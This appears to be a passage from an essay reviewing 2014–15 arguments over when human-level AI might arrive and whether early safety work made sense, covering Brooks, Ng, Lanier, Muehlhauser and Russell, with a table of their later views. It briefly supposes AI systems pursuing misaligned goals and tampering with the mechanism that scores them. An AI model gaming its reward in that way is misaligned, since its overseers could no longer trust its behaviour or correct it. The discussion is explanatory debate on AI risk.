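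Brooks's example was the Roomba, which he thought was perhaps as purposeful as any robot then in use. It can find its way around rearranged furniture and keep circling a dirty patch until it is clean. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and nothing in its program represents a house. Brooks thought that deep learning would not provide the missing understanding, because a network could detect cats in videos without grasping that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The cat example was doubtful even in 2014. When the ImageNet network of 2012 was given a picture of a leopard, its other guesses were all kinds of cat, so it had learned something about which animals resemble each other.

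Brooks also appealed to history, noting that people had flown winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions, concluded that forecasters "just guess", and wrote in the same post that the time scale was "a completely open question". But that uncertainty supports a wide range of dates, including some early ones, so Brooks did not know that human-level machines were centuries away.

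Brooks made his best argument a few months later, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He observed that when a person does something well, we can usually assume they have related abilities. Someone who can label a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby, and would never mistake a collage of baby parts for a real one. A network that produced the same label in 2014 might fail at both, and was no help to a robot that had to pick the baby up. People who judged the network by its label therefore greatly overestimated its abilities.

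This explains the old mistake about chess and is still good advice for anyone watching a demonstration. It does not show how long the missing competence will take to build. Brooks admitted that nobody knew, and that the labelling was much better than researchers would have predicted five years earlier. He also recalled that many researchers had wrongly thought backpropagation had no future. Later networks learned to outline the baby and to recognise the collage as a collage, though no robot on sale can yet care for a baby.

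### Ng's comparison with Mars

Andrew Ng, who had left Stanford and Google to become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal of the concern in early 2015. He told Splinter's reporter that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on them productively now. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than earlier technologies had.

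Ng thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that amount, so people must learn in a very different way. Machines still need far more text than people do, but they became good translators anyway because companies supplied the extra text and computing power.

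In an interview that September with Harris (2015), *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, Ng gave a more technical reason. He said that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a program learns to map an input to an output, such as an email to the label "spam". He called this "such a narrow form of learning" and said that researchers had not found the right ideas for other kinds.

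In their basic training, large language models also learn to map X to Y, where X is a stretch of text and Y is the piece that comes next. Y comes from the text itself, so nobody has to write labels, and predicting it well requires some grasp of grammar, facts and reasoning. Ng described the method of 2015 correctly but underestimated how general the results of such a narrow form of training could become.

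He also suggested that fear of superintelligence might have just passed its peak, but said he could be wrong. In March 2016, having already served on the AAAI panel, he repeated the Mars comparison and told Fortune (2016) that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

### The warning about another winter

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) argued that every few years people promise too much about AI, disappointment follows, and funding, companies and careers suffer. He blamed a quasi-religious "mythology" of machines that will surpass people, and thought it distracted from real problems, such as companies' failure to pay the translators whose work trains translation programs.

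The history only partly supports Lanier. The collapse of the late 1980s followed promises about products and government projects, not about superintelligence, and people who warn of a danger several decades away are not promising a product. But such warnings can make AI sound more powerful than it is and attract investors, so his concern had some basis.

Lanier also argued that it is absurd to say accelerating progress must soon reach its goal when nobody knows how far away the goal is. Dreyfus made essentially the same objection in 1965. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the goal is remote.

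### What the replies established

MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) was a reply to Lanier and the people who had commented on his essay. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote it, was MIRI's director at the time and later wrote the studies of past forecasts discussed in earlier sections. One commenter, the physicist Lee Smolin, had complained that people worried about AI offered only a prediction from Moore's law. Muehlhauser denied relying on Moore's law, and added that he and Bostrom expected human-level machines later than the most-cited AI researchers did.

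His reason for starting early was that making such machines safe might take several decades of preparation. If the work takes thirty years, researchers who start now will finish in time for machines that arrive in forty years but not for machines that arrive in twenty. Someone who thinks early arrival unlikely can therefore still want to begin. Brundage made the same point about the many articles that tried to refute Bostrom by listing what current systems could not do. Their lists were often accurate, but Bostrom had allowed for decades of further work.

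Russell replied to Brooks that a machine can be dangerous without malice. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Bostrom's institute, FHI, that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that does not quite match what people want. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports his view that nobody has to prove that AI will end the world, and that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" would be enough. This standard is too low, because people can make such arguments for many imaginary disasters. The case for spending money also depends on how large the possibility is and whether early work would reduce it.

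Delayed arrival does not by itself refute Ng's claim that early work could not be productive. Russell answered that claim in Quanta Magazine by describing problems that people could already study. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers what that person values. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should conclude that its owner values coffee. Another was proving that a system could never tamper with the mechanism that scores it, though Russell admitted such proofs might be impossible for programs that rewrite themselves.

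Later events supported Russell on this point. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs using a score learned from people's judgements of the programs' behaviour, a method related to the one he had described. OpenAI later used the 2017 method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. People did find useful work to do long before any superintelligent machine existed, though the method has not solved how to control one.

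Russell was less convincing about how far away human-level AI was. He told Quanta Magazine that if researchers solved "two or three" problems, such as planning in large abstract steps instead of tiny physical ones, he could see no clear major obstacle to reaching it. Bar-Hillel had warned half a century earlier that the few problems remaining after an early success might be the hardest.

### Where the participants stand now

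| Person | View in 2011–15 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | A 50% chance of human-level machines by 2028 | Still gave even odds for 2028 in 2025, for what he calls "minimal AGI" |
| Yoshua Bengio | AI research might hit a wall near the human level | Said in 2023 that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, not decades or centuries; founded a safety organisation in 2025 |
| Stuart Russell | Prepare now, because a few breakthroughs might be enough | Signed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and public support |
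| Nick Bostrom | More probability on late dates than the polls gave | Argued in a 2026 paper that people now alive might gain from rapid development even at a considerable risk of catastrophe |
| Rodney Brooks | No malevolent AI for centuries | Publishes a yearly review of his dated predictions; argued in 2025 that current humanoid robots would not learn dexterity |
| Andrew Ng | Superintelligence too remote to work on | Still called AGI overhyped in 2025 |

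Bengio changed his mind most clearly, and he attributed this to language models being more capable than he had expected. Bostrom still thinks the danger is real, but he now also stresses how many people will die of age and disease while waiting for medical advances that superintelligence might bring. Brooks and Ng remain broadly sceptical, though machines can now do many things that those of 2014 could not.

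The people who worried in 2014 did not predict dates especially well. Muehlhauser and Bostrom put more weight on distant years than the experts did, and the experts have since moved their own dates closer. Legg's forecast, the boldest in the table, could still prove right or wrong by 2028. The case for early preparation held up better than the timing because it never depended on predicting fast progress.

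Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, a 2024 retrospective, credits Bostrom's book with turning AI safety from a "silly" concern into a "serious" one, but argues that the book treats programs too much like people. The article says that code contains nothing equivalent to desire, and calls ChatGPT a "zombie librarian". Russell's reply to Brooks applies here too, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without wanting anything. The author accepts this in theory, but doubts that a machine without feelings could make genuine discoveries.

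The journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the concern about AI in 2015, after a conference at which Bostrom, Russell and Musk spoke, but has since changed his mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist. He had assumed that if the matter were important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought, or had little reason to try.

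Matthews now works for a funder that supports AI safety research, so he is not a neutral judge. AI's success also shows only that its importance was worth taking seriously, and he does not claim it proves the worst fears correct. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.
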